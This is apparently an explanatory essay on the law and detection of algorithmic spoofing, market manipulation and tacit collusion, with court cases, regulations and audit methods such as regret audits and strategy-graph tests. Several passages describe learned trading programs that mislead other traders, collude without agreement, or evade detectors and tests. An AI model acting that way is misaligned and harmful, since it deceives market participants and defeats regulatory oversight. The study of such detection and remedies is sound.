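The US Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders may cancel orders that they meant to execute when they placed them. Prosecutors must therefore prove that the trader intended to cancel when placing the order, but not that the order moved the price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to break this rule. The ban does not cover shares, where the SEC relies on older laws against fraud and manipulation that also depend on the trader's state of mind.

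The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation mainly by its effects. It prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and its examples include algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. Regulators do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Traders have a defense if they can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. Prosecutors in both places generally still have to prove intent before someone can be imprisoned for manipulative trading.

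### A decoy built to order

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, paid a programmer to write two trading programs and ran them for about ten weeks in 2011. He was the first person federally convicted of spoofing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale just above the market price, then posted large buy orders at rising prices until somebody bought the five. It then tried to buy five contracts one price step lower and posted orders to sell 184, and the price fell far enough for the purchase to go through. The round took about two thirds of a second. Each contract covers 25,000 pounds of copper, so the one-step difference in price earned about $62. Coscia's programs did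 this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as anyone traded against part of one, or once the small order had been filled. Consistent with this design, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, but only 0.08% of his large orders did.

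Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that anyone could have traded against his while they were open. Judge Ripple compared Coscia's orders with stop-loss orders, which sell an asset once it falls to a certain price. A trader who places one wants it to trade if the price falls that far, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade at all. The court upheld his three-year prison sentence.

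Without Park's testimony and the cancellation rules in the code, prosecutors would have had little evidence except statistics. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* points out that the ruling may not support a conviction based on statistics alone.

### The developer of a client's tool

Navinder Sarao, a stock-index futures trader in London, also commissioned software, which kept large sell orders a few steps from the best price and moved them as the market moved, so they rarely traded. He used such orders heavily on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

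Sarao had complained in an email to a programmer that other traders kept hitting his "spoofs". He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and agreed to give up $12.9 million in profits. A civil settlement added a penalty of about $25.7 million. He then helped prosecutors, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in jail.

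Sarao testified against Jitesh Thakkar, among others. Thakkar's company had built one of Sarao's programs, which included a function that kept an order at the back of the queue at its price, so that other traders' orders would trade first. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding Sarao's spoofing. At trial in 2019, the judge dismissed the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence that the two men had agreed to break the law. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. Thakkar's company later settled a civil case with the CFTC.

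It is therefore hard to convict a developer without proof that the developer knew what the client planned. The developers of a self-learning program may know less than Thakkar, who at least had a list of the functions his client wanted.

### When the firm pays

Regulators have found it easier to hold trading firms responsible. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Tower Research Capital LLC* concerns three traders on one team who spoofed stock-index futures thousands of times in 2012 and 2013. They displayed only a small part of their genuine orders but the full size of the false ones. They often used an order splitter, which broke the false orders into smaller ones of random size, to make the scheme harder to notice.

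Tower fired the traders in early 2014 and settled in 2019. It paid $32.6 million to compensate other traders for their losses, a $24.4 million penalty, and $10.5 million in disgorgement of profits. The CFTC did not have to show that Tower's managers knew about the scheme, because American futures law makes a firm strictly liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs.

JPMorgan paid $920.2 million in 2020 for hundreds of thousands of false orders that its traders, including the heads of two trading desks, had placed in precious metals and US government bond futures between 2008 and 2016 (CFTC, 2020). The sum consisted of $436.4 million in penalties, $311.7 million in compensation and $172.0 million in disgorgement. The CFTC also found that the bank's brokerage arm had failed to supervise its employees and had not stopped them despite alerts from its own surveillance system,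 questions from the exchange and the CFTC, and allegations by one of its traders.

If disgorgement roughly measures what each firm gained, Tower paid about 6.4 times its gain and JPMorgan about 5.3 times. Ignoring legal fees and lost customers, a firm that cared only about money would expect to profit from spoofing if it thought it would be caught less than 16% of the time at Tower's ratio, or 19% at JPMorgan's. If regulators could rarely prove a violation because a program had learned the tactic by itself, the same fines would deter much less.

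### American enforcement since 2025

In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three former JPMorgan traders and ruled that spoofing counts as fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. The evidence again went well beyond trading records. It included testimony from cooperating witnesses and chat messages that two of the traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, wrote at the time, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The CFTC's separate lawsuit against Smith and Nowak ended in December 2025 with consent judgments, and Smith must pay $200,000, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

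A week earlier, the CFTC had dropped a case that lacked this kind of evidence. It had accused the energy trading firm Logista and its chief executive of spoofing oil and gas futures in early 2020. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) says that the alleged false orders made up, on average, more than 80% of the contracts waiting at their price. The defendants replied that the firm's documents did not support the accusation, that it rested mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures, and that nobody could tell these orders from ordinary ones. The CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently before the judge had ruled on those arguments, so it sets no precedent. But a case against a learned strategy would probably look more like Logista's than Coscia's, with unusual orders and no incriminating messages.

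The CFTC also lost five commissioners during 2025, which left a new chairman as the only member of the five-seat commission (Paul, Weiss, *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*). Its enforcement director, David Miller, has said that the agency will stop using enforcement cases to set policy, but he named disruptive trading, including spoofing, as one of five priorities (Clifford Chance, 2026). A new policy on firms that report their own violations took effect in May 2026 (Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Division of Enforcement Issues New Cooperation Policy*). It could matter for learned strategies because the firm that runs a program is likely to notice the program's tactics first.

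### Manipulation with real trades

Some manipulation cases over algorithmic trading involve no false orders. In 2014 the SEC brought its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research. In a typical trade in 2009, Athena committed to sell shares in Nasdaq's closing auction and bought most of them in the last two seconds before the close. These purchases pushed up the closing price, and Athena then sold at that price. Its staff called the algorithm Gravy and discussed its effect on prices in emails. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

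Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, made money from a weakness in an American broker's market-making program, which adjusted its price by the same amount after each trade, however small the trade was. If such a program starts at 10.00 kroner and raises its price by 0.10 after every purchase, a trader who buys 100 shares five times pays 10.20 on average and lifts the price to 10.50. Selling all 500 shares at that price in a single trade makes a profit of 150 kroner.

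An Oslo court convicted the two men of manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court cleared them in 2012. Their trades were genuine, and the price moved because of how the broker had programmed its software. Norway applied the EU's market-abuse rules at the time, so even a test based on effects does not cover every way of exploiting a predictable opponent. A solver that modelled the broker's software accurately would find the same tactic.

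In the largest current dispute, India's market regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street in July 2025 of manipulating an index of bank shares. SEBI alleged that the firm bought the shares and related futures in the morning, which pushed the index up, while taking much larger positions in options that would gain if the index fell, and then sold the shares. SEBI said that on one day in January 2024, Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.3 billion on the options. The alleged trading is similar to moving a benchmark to profit from a contract tied to it.

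Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trading as arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between related assets. Its lawyer told an appeals tribunal that the bank shares rose at times while the firm was selling them (Bloomberg, in Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier investigations by SEBI and the stock exchange found no evidence against it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

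SEBI lifted its trading ban on Jane Street after the firm deposited the alleged gains of 48.4 billion rupees, or about $503 million. The firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026. The tribunal has not decided whether the trading was manipulative. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on a narrower question, whether SEBI must hand over more detailed order records.

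The dispute is difficult because the same trades could serve either purpose. A firm may sell options and buy shares because the options are priced too high relative to the shares, or because it wants to distort the index. With human traders, a court can look for messages that explain why they made the trades. A solver's records would show only that this combination of trades had the highest expected profit.

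### A strategy nobody chose

Suppose a firm trains a solver to maximize trading profit, and the solver learns to place and cancel large orders, as Byrd's Q-learning program did. The firm's trading records might look like Coscia's, with small orders that often trade and large ones that almost never do. But the developers never asked for decoy orders, and the law does not treat the program as a person who can form an intention.

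The American definition of spoofing might not cover these orders either. In the market studied by Cartea and colleagues, a large order misleads other traders but can also be profitable if someone trades against it. A solver might cancel such an order in 95% of cases and let it trade in the rest, depending on what happens next. That is closer to Ripple's description of a lawful conditional order than to Coscia's orders, which he never wanted to trade. A strategy could therefore deceive other traders and still fall outside the ban, because it doesn't always cancel its misleading orders.

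Recklessness could fill part of this gap. The CFTC's broader anti-fraud rule, Regulation 180.1, covers reckless as well as intentional deception, and the agency also used it against Tower. Courts usually require an extreme departure from ordinary care. A firm that tested its program thoroughly and still missed the tactic would probably not be reckless. A firm would be in a much weaker position if it had trained the program in a simulator where false orders were profitable, let it cancel orders freely and never checked what it had learned. If employees recognized the pattern and left the program running, the firm would find it hard to defend that as an accident.

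A firm's strict liability for its employees' violations helps enforcement less than the Tower case suggests, because it applies only if a person committed a violation. A court could decide that a program counts as the firm's agent, but the rule refers to an "official, agent, or other person", and extending it to software would be a large step.

A charge of failing to supervise does not require proof that anyone intended to deceive, but the CFTC's supervision rule covers only firms registered with it. JPMorgan's brokerage arm was registered, but Tower had withdrawn its registrations in March 2012. In the stock market, the SEC requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to control the risks of their software. It fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 after a faulty program flooded the market with orders nobody intended and lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Such charges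 are a realistic way to punish a firm for a learned strategy, although the fines have been far smaller than in the big spoofing cases.

European regulators could act against learned spoofing more directly, since they need only show that the orders gave misleading signals. In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that managers are responsible for what their trading programs do. A manager who uses a complicated model has chosen it over a simpler one, so the model's unexpected behavior is no excuse.

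Hall suggested building the regulator's rules into a program's training and then testing whether the program follows them or has only learned to avoid getting caught. The testing matters because Byrd's guided programs scored low on the recognizer but may have found other ways to mislead traders.

Even under an effects test, a solver that uses only genuine trades would be hard to judge. A program that buys after good news may be responding to the news or starting a bubble. The defence of legitimate reasons then makes purpose relevant again, and it is unclear whose reasons would count.

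### Why collusion without an agreement is generally legal

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. European law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but allows firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". So two market makers who have not communicated about their prices break no rule if they both ask 103 because each expects the other to retaliate against a lower price.

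The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the standard justification for requiring an agreement in 1962. A firm with few rivals cannot help considering how they will react to a price cut, and a judge cannot sensibly order it to stop. If the judge instead ordered it to charge less, the court would have to decide how much less and would become a price regulator. Courts therefore look for signs of an agreement, such as the telephone calls among Nasdaq dealers.

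Two separately trained solvers would leave no such signs. Dou and colleagues note in an earlier version of their trading study, from 2023, that their programs colluded without the communication or explicit coordination that might break competition law. Manipulation law would not help much either, because a speculator who buys 1/4 instead of 1/3 places no false order.

Competitors who agreed to train their programs in compatible ways could break the law even if the programs never communicated. The 2023 version of Dou's study compares over-pruning by firms that use similar algorithms to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier. The comparison fits if the firms know that their rivals use the same software and rely on it to limit competition, but not if they separately bought a popular product that happened to trade too cautiously.

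A further obstacle in American securities markets is that competition law must sometimes give way where it clashes with securities regulation, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007).

### New rules for shared pricing software

Recent American laws and settlements mostly address this kind of shared software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, for basing its recommendations on competing landlords' confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 imposes no fine, but it bars RealPage from training its models on confidential data less than a year old and requires it to remove features that kept rents from falling.

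New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates rents among competitors, if they do so knowingly or with reckless disregard. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using one as part of a conspiracy and pressuring another business to adopt its recommendations. It also makes it easier to bring a lawsuit to trial, because plaintiffs' initial complaints no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

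Competitors do not break federal antitrust law just by using the same software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program, finding that the licences did not in themselves restrain competition.

For trading firms, these changes matter most if a supplier sells one solver to several competitors and trains it on their confidential orders. They do not prevent a firm from training its own program on public prices. If two firms did that and their programs learned to avoid undercutting each other, the firms' legal position would be the same as under the old laws.

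### Whether to change the law

The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed making it illegal to use pricing programs that keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing competition, whether or not the firms ever communicated. In a 2018 article, he argued that the law requires evidence of an agreement partly because judges cannot read people's minds. Judges can, however, test a pricing program, for instance by giving it data in which a rival has cut its price.

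A ban on strategies that punish rivals would cover price-trigger strategies and Pavlov. It would not cover over-pruning, in which programs earn extra profit without punishing anyone, or a seller who exploits a regret-minimizing rival by drawing prices from a fixed distribution. The harder problem is telling punishment from competition, because a firm that matches a rival's price cut may only want to keep its customers. A badly drafted ban could discourage the quick price cuts that competition law is supposed to encourage.

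Gina-Gail Fletcher's *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) argues that American law ties liability for manipulation to a state of mind that algorithms cannot legally have. She adds that it is nearly impossible to prove what the people behind a program intended, except in the most blatant cases, so punishment is too uncertain to deter. In the same year, Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl reached a similar conclusion about self-learning programs whose decisions nobody can explain. They added that such programs make both intent and causation hard to prove, and that the problem extends to tacit collusion.

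One remedy would be to make firms liable for the harm their programs cause, regardless of intent. The main objection is that honest market makers also cancel nearly all their orders. If a regulator could punish them whenever a cancelled order misled somebody, they might post fewer orders and quote wider spreads. No regulator has yet brought a case over a strategy that a program taught itself, but this is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a law based on intent gives investigators little reason to look for such strategies.

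The case for civil liability without intent is stronger for spoofing than for collusion. A firm chooses the program's goal, the simulator and the permitted actions, so it can reduce the risk before trading starts, and the CFTC already knows how to estimate the losses from false orders. With collusion, nobody can yet reliably estimate what the competitive price would have been, so a firm could be penalized for ordinary profits. Prison sentences are harder to justify in either case if nobody knew what the program was doing.

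Liability would also change what solvers learn, but only if their developers subtract the expected penalty from the payoffs in training. Under the American ban, a firm has a reason not to examine its program too closely, because knowing about the tactic could become evidence of intent. If the firm were liable regardless of intent, it would be better off finding out whether its program uses the tactic.

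## Detection: could regulators recognize learned collusion or manipulation?

Making firms liable for the strategies their programs learn would achieve little if regulators couldn't identify those strategies. Spoofing is easier to find than collusion because every false order leaves a record. Collusion consists largely of things traders don't do, such as narrowing a spread or buying another hundred shares, and no database records those.

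### What order records show

After the flash crash of 2010, the SEC ordered American exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This shared database records each order in shares and listed options from when a broker receives it until it trades or is canceled. Codes link the orders to customers, so investigators can piece together what one trader did on several exchanges. The database doesn't cover futures, where Coscia, Sarao and Tower's traders spoofed. Futures exchanges keep their own order records, which the CFTC can obtain.

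In the European Union, trading venues must keep order records for five years, including a code for the person or algorithm behind each decision. An investigator can therefore separate one program's orders from the firm's other orders, which outside researchers can't do. The UK has similar rules.

EU rules also require firms to test a trading algorithm before they use it, reassess their systems every year and monitor their own orders for signs of manipulation. Firms and venues that suspect market abuse must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report, even if the order was never executed.

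The testing rules are meant mainly to catch programs that malfunction and disrupt the market, but a program that has learned to spoof is working as trained. If a firm tests it on recorded prices, which don't react to new orders, the results won't show that its false orders move the market. Someone reading through the orders could still notice the pattern.

### Spoofing alerts and honest cancellations

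Surveillance software looks for a typical sequence in which a trader places a large order on one side of the book and a small one on the other, then quickly cancels the large one once the small one trades. It can also compare how often a trader's large and small orders execute. In Coscia's case, the small orders executed more than 400 times as often.

Honest market makers also produce order sequences that resemble spoofing. Suppose one offers 300 shares for sale and bids for 1,000, and somebody buys the 300. The purchase suggests that the price is about to rise, so the market maker cancels its bid and posts a higher one. To tell this from spoofing, the software has to check whether the trader bid again after canceling, since a spoofer would have lost interest in buying.

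Honest cancellations are so common that even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose one order sequence in 10,000 is spoofing, and the software flags 90% of spoofing sequences and 1% of honest ones. In a million sequences, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct.

Repeated spoofing is easier to detect. A trader with 1,000 honest sequences a day would trigger about ten alerts, while one who spoofed in 200 of 1,000 would trigger almost 190. But this works only if false alarms are random, because a market maker whose normal strategy resembles spoofing will also trigger alerts all day.

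A learned strategy could be less repetitive than Coscia's, especially if a solver mixed false orders with real ones. In simulations, manipulators that train against a detector become harder for it to spot. Investigators could then look at profits instead of patterns. If a firm's large orders lose money whenever they are filled, but the firm keeps posting them and makes the money back on the other side of the book, it is probably using them to mislead. Investigators could apply this test without emails or witnesses, although an American court would still want proof of intent. The test would miss the strategies that Cartea and colleagues found, in which the large order can itself be profitable.

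Spoofing across markets is harder to detect. Futures on a share index trade in Chicago, and funds that track the same index trade on the stock exchanges. Their prices move together, so a false order for the futures can move the price of the fund. The SEC's database would contain only the trade in the fund, and the futures exchange's records would contain only the cancelled orders.

Combining the two sets of records is hard when events are milliseconds apart. American rules allow brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, which is longer than many of Coscia's large orders lasted. A trader can also send false orders through one broker and real ones through another, so neither broker's surveillance software detects the whole pattern.

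### Looking for collusion in prices

A price screen is a statistical test that picks out markets for closer investigation. Christie and Schultz's count of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq was very successful because dealers followed a visible and strange convention of avoiding those quotes. Programs that learn to compete less aggressively need not favour round numbers, so a similar count could miss them.

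Without such an oddity, high prices or profits are weak evidence of collusion. Bichler and colleagues point out that prices under collusion can closely resemble those under competition, particularly when market conditions keep changing. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that high profits supported a case for tacit collusion in some simulations but not necessarily in others. It also warns against treating any departure from the one-shot equilibrium as suspicious, because realistic market models rarely settle there.

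Regulators can do better than outside researchers because they know which firm placed each order. They could calculate how much each market maker earned after prices had moved, or check whether several firms narrowed their spreads right after one of them undercut the rest, then widened them again together. But the other firms might have narrowed their spreads only to keep their customers, or because all the firms had received the same news.

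### Testing how a program reacts

Shock tests avoid some of this ambiguity because the tester decides what happens and when. Dou and colleagues could disturb their simulated market and watch the programs trade more aggressively. But a regulator would need the firm to hand over a working copy of its program or answer questions about what the program would do.

Joseph Harrington proposed inspecting the code of pricing programs and testing their behaviour. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang object in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a neural network's code reveals little about what it will do, and that inspection might expose trade secrets. They add that a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a program could receive in a real market, and that firms could hide collusion from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

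Inspectors could still learn a lot by checking which data a program receives. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulates sellers that change their prices at different times. Collusion among them depended strongly on the information their programs used to set prices, as it did for Dou's speculators.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, developed a test that needs a program's answers but not its code or training data. In a market like Calvano's, the auditor asks what both programs would charge in each of the 225 possible situations and draws an arrow from each situation to the one that would follow. The auditor can then follow the arrows from any starting point to find the prices on which the pair settles.

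If the programs compete, most arrows lead directly to those prices, whereas if they collude, most routes first pass through a price war. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore look for a bottleneck, a single situation that many routes pass through. They began with a small game with three prices, nine situations and 101 known equilibria. In the 28 equilibria that the test classifies as competitive, no situation lay on any route except its own. In the 25 with full collusion, between five and eight routes passed through the same situation.

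They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. Bottleneck size correlated at 0.67 with Calvano's measure of profit gain. Among pairs that gave the most weight to future profits and had a gain above 80%, the median bottleneck lay on 223 of 224 routes. The test does not require estimating demand or the competitive price, which is a large advantage in financial markets.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn present it as a way to choose cases for investigation, not as proof of collusion. They have no cutoff that works in every market, and a bottleneck can come from arbitrary answers in situations that were rare in training. The random tables in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study show how easily structure appears without any learned punishment. A good shock test should also include a price rise, because many of the study's trained programs reacted to rises and cuts in the same way.

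The bottleneck test also misses collusion enforced by permanent punishment. In 27 of the 28 equilibria that it classifies as competitive, the sellers can sustain a high price by threatening to compete forever after any deviation. The situations leading to that high price form a small separate group, and the test covers only the largest group. Q-learning programs rarely learned such strategies, but a solver might.

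Solvers would be harder to audit because they choose actions at random with calculated probabilities, so each situation can lead to many others instead of just one. They also use more information than the last round's prices. If two sellers with 15 prices remembered three rounds instead of one, there would be more than 11 million situations, and an order book has far more. An auditor would have to sample them and might miss the price war. A program that keeps learning could also change its strategy after the audit.

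### Regret audits

Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed auditing a firm's trading records for regret, the extra profit it could have made by choosing differently. They reason that a competitive firm makes the most profitable choice it can, given what the other firms are doing. A firm fails the audit if its records show that it repeatedly passed up a more profitable choice.

In the two-trader example, each cartel member would have earned 1/64 more per round by buying 3/8 instead of 1/4 while the rival's purchases stayed the same. This regret is 12.5% of the trader's profit, so the audit flags the trader. If both traders buy the competitive quantity of 1/3, neither has any regret and both pass.

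Partial restraint is harder to catch. If both traders buy *x*, each has regret of (1 − 3*x*)²/4 per round. Going halfway from the competitive quantity to the cartel's captures three quarters of the extra profit, the same share as the programs in Dou's low-noise market, but leaves regret of only 1/256, or about 3% of profit. An auditor who tolerates mistakes of that size would miss it.

A solver that plans over many rounds could have no regret by its own measure and still fail the audit, because the audit leaves out the price war that would follow if the solver undercut a rival.

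The audit also catches programs that trade too cautiously because of bad luck in training. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that this kind of audit can identify both learned collusion and algorithms that make statistical mistakes. A shock test would miss algorithms that make such mistakes, because they don't punish anyone. In the earlier example of over-pruning, aggressive orders earned 11 on average and cautious ones 10. The program stopped placing aggressive orders after one loss, but an auditor who averaged the results of 1,600 of them would usually be within 1 of the true average.

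To calculate regret, the auditor must know what other prices would have earned. Hartline, Long and Zhang require the firm to record its price, its sales and the probability with which its program chose each price. Suppose the program charges one price in one round out of 50 and sells 0.4 units each time. The auditor enters 0.4 × 50 = 20 for each of those rounds and zero for the other 49, so the average is 0.4, the correct figure for that price.

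This method works only if the program sometimes tries every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes that requirement. For a price the firm never charges, the auditor assumes the firm would have sold as much as it does at the next lower price it charges. This may overstate the firm's regret, but a colluding firm cannot avoid detection by never trying the competitive price.

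### Collusion that passes a simple regret test

The simplest audit would check whether one fixed price would have earned the firm more than the prices it actually charged. Some collusion passes this test. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

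Suppose the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller uses private information to identify buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which earns about 0.178 per round. The best fixed price, about 0.52, would earn slightly less, 0.177, because it would lose the buyers with low valuations. The first seller therefore has no regret on the simple test, even though both sellers charge most buyers well above the competitive price.

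The stricter test measures internal regret, which Hartline and his co-authors call calibrated regret, separately for each price. The first seller fails this test because its profit would have risen to about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

Hartline and colleagues proved that such failures don't require private information. They constructed a market in which one seller steers a common type of learning algorithm towards high prices. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and in the long run the simple test finds no regret for either.

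They also point out that two sellers cannot both pass the stricter test in the long run while charging such prices. In the earlier example, where one seller exploited a regret minimizer by drawing its prices at random, the regret minimizer would pass, so the audit would catch the other seller. That seller earned about 0.37 per round, but it could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less than its rival, whose price settled just below 1.

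### Costs and the amount of data

The auditor usually doesn't know a firm's costs, and a high price may be reasonable for a firm with high costs. The audit therefore passes a firm if its regret is low for at least one plausible cost. Hartline and colleagues tested how much this matters, using Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. At its true cost of 0.1, one seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003, and the seller would have passed.

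A market maker's main cost is the money it loses to informed traders, which does not appear on any invoice. A regulator could estimate this cost from how prices moved after the firm's trades, but it changes during the day, and the audit assumes it is fixed.

The audit can also wrongly flag ordinary trading. A fund that buys slowly to keep the price down gives up profit now for a better price later, even if it has no rivals. A round-by-round audit would count the forgone profit as regret unless the auditor allowed for how the fund's orders affect the prices it pays later.

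Both versions of the audit need a great deal of data. In the 2025 version, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T\ \ge\ 2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\Big)^2$$

where *k* is the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest one, *r* the regret that the auditor tolerates, α the accepted chance of error and π the lowest probability with which the program chooses any price it uses. With 15 prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.01, a 5% chance of error and π = 0.01, this comes to about 418 billion rounds. A program that made a thousand decisions a second would need 13 years.

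The formula covers the worst case, and the estimates for the Q-learning sellers came from only a million rounds. Hartline and colleagues consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions. Electronic trading is frequent enough, but market conditions would change many times before an auditor had collected enough data for a guarantee.

### How researchers caught colluding poker players

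Online poker sites have long had to look for players who secretly help each other. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) presents a method that measures how much each player's actions help or hurt everyone at the table, and it doesn't need a list of suspicious tactics.

They had no suitable records of known human colluders, so they used CFR to create artificial colluders, computing strategies for two partners who each valued a dollar won by the other at 90 cents. Fourteen programs of different types then played a shortened version of three-player hold'em, with a million hands for every possible group of three. Of the 91 possible pairs, two were deliberate colluders, one pair strong and the other weak. Some of the other programs helped whoever sat next to them, as a bad player might do by accident.

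For every action, the method estimates how much each player could expect to win before and after it, assuming that everyone continues with a standard CFR strategy. It enters the changes in a table such as this one:

| Effect on | Actions of A | Actions of B | Actions of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +2 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 |

A's actions cost A 3 and C 5 but earned B 8. One way to score a pair is to add up the effects both players had on themselves and each other. For A and B, this gives −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12, while the other two pairs have negative scores. Another way is to compare how each player treated the suspected partner with how it treated the third player.

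Both deliberate pairs ranked among the top four of the 91 pairs, whichever score and standard strategy the researchers used. The weak colluders stood out even though they lost money overall, so a search for unusually successful players would have missed them. The method still worked with 100,000 hands per group instead of a million, and some professionals play more than 400,000 hands a year. However, the accidental helpers also ranked near the top, and one such pair sometimes came first. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore see the scores as a way to decide whom to investigate.

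Regulators have the records identifying players that the method needs, but they lack a known game. Poker's rules fix what every hand is worth, but a regulator would need a model of the market to estimate how each order affected other traders' profits, and a competitive strategy to use as the standard.

Tacit collusion also looks different from secret partnership. In the two-trader game, a trader who holds back loses less than the other gains, so the first score would rise. But on an anonymous exchange, this restraint helps every competing buyer equally, so the second score, which measures special treatment, would not detect it. The method is more promising for detecting firms that secretly share profits or programs that recognize particular rivals and compete less aggressively against them.

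### Remedies

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to prevent collusion by reducing a program's reward during training when its behaviour depended on whether its rival had just undercut it. If a program charges a high price 90% of the time after its rival has held back, but only 20% of the time after its rival has undercut it, the difference of 70 percentage points determines the size of the penalty. They also added invented experiences to the training data, in which a program undercuts its rival and nothing bad happens.

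In a market like Calvano's, this cut the profit gain from 88% to less than 1%. The invented experiences alone had little effect. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, because two programs can each learn to charge the monopoly price whatever the other does. The combination also worked with neural networks, with three sellers if the penalty was strong enough, and in a market where firms choose quantities. In that last market, giving programs only a noisy version of their rivals' quantities reduced collusion less.

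The method requires control over the program's training, so a regulator would have to impose it or persuade firms to adopt it. It also wouldn't fit trading well. Sivachandran and Paleja let the designer decide which actions count as undercutting, but in a market the same price cut could be competition or a reaction to news. A rival may lower its price because it has learned bad news about the asset, and a market maker that ignored the cut would lose money.

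*When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed in a simulated market with ten dealers that an exchange can intervene without access to any trading program. Each dealer was a learning program that chose how far to quote from a reference price, between one and seven ticks (the smallest price steps). The exchange normally divided customers' orders equally among the dealers. In about one decision in five, it announced beforehand that it would send more orders to the dealers whose quotes were closest to the reference price.

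The main experiment compared interventions aimed at calm periods, when wide spreads are harder to justify by risk, with the same interventions at random times. After the dealers had adapted, the targeted interventions reduced trading costs in calm periods by 0.040 ticks, from 6.347 to 6.307. These costs fell in all 20 groups of dealers the researchers trained. But costs in risky periods rose by 0.131 ticks, and customers paid slightly more overall. The overall cost fell in most of the other market versions they tested, including two in which some orders always went to tighter quotes.

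Wu and colleagues also briefly forced one dealer to undercut the others. Dealers usually returned to wide quotes within ten decisions, but the researchers found no sign that the others had punished the undercutting. Under the normal rules, a tighter quote won no extra orders, so the dealers had little reason to compete. An exchange with wide spreads should therefore check whether its rules reward tighter quotes before anyone accuses the dealers of collusion.

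### What the authorities say and do

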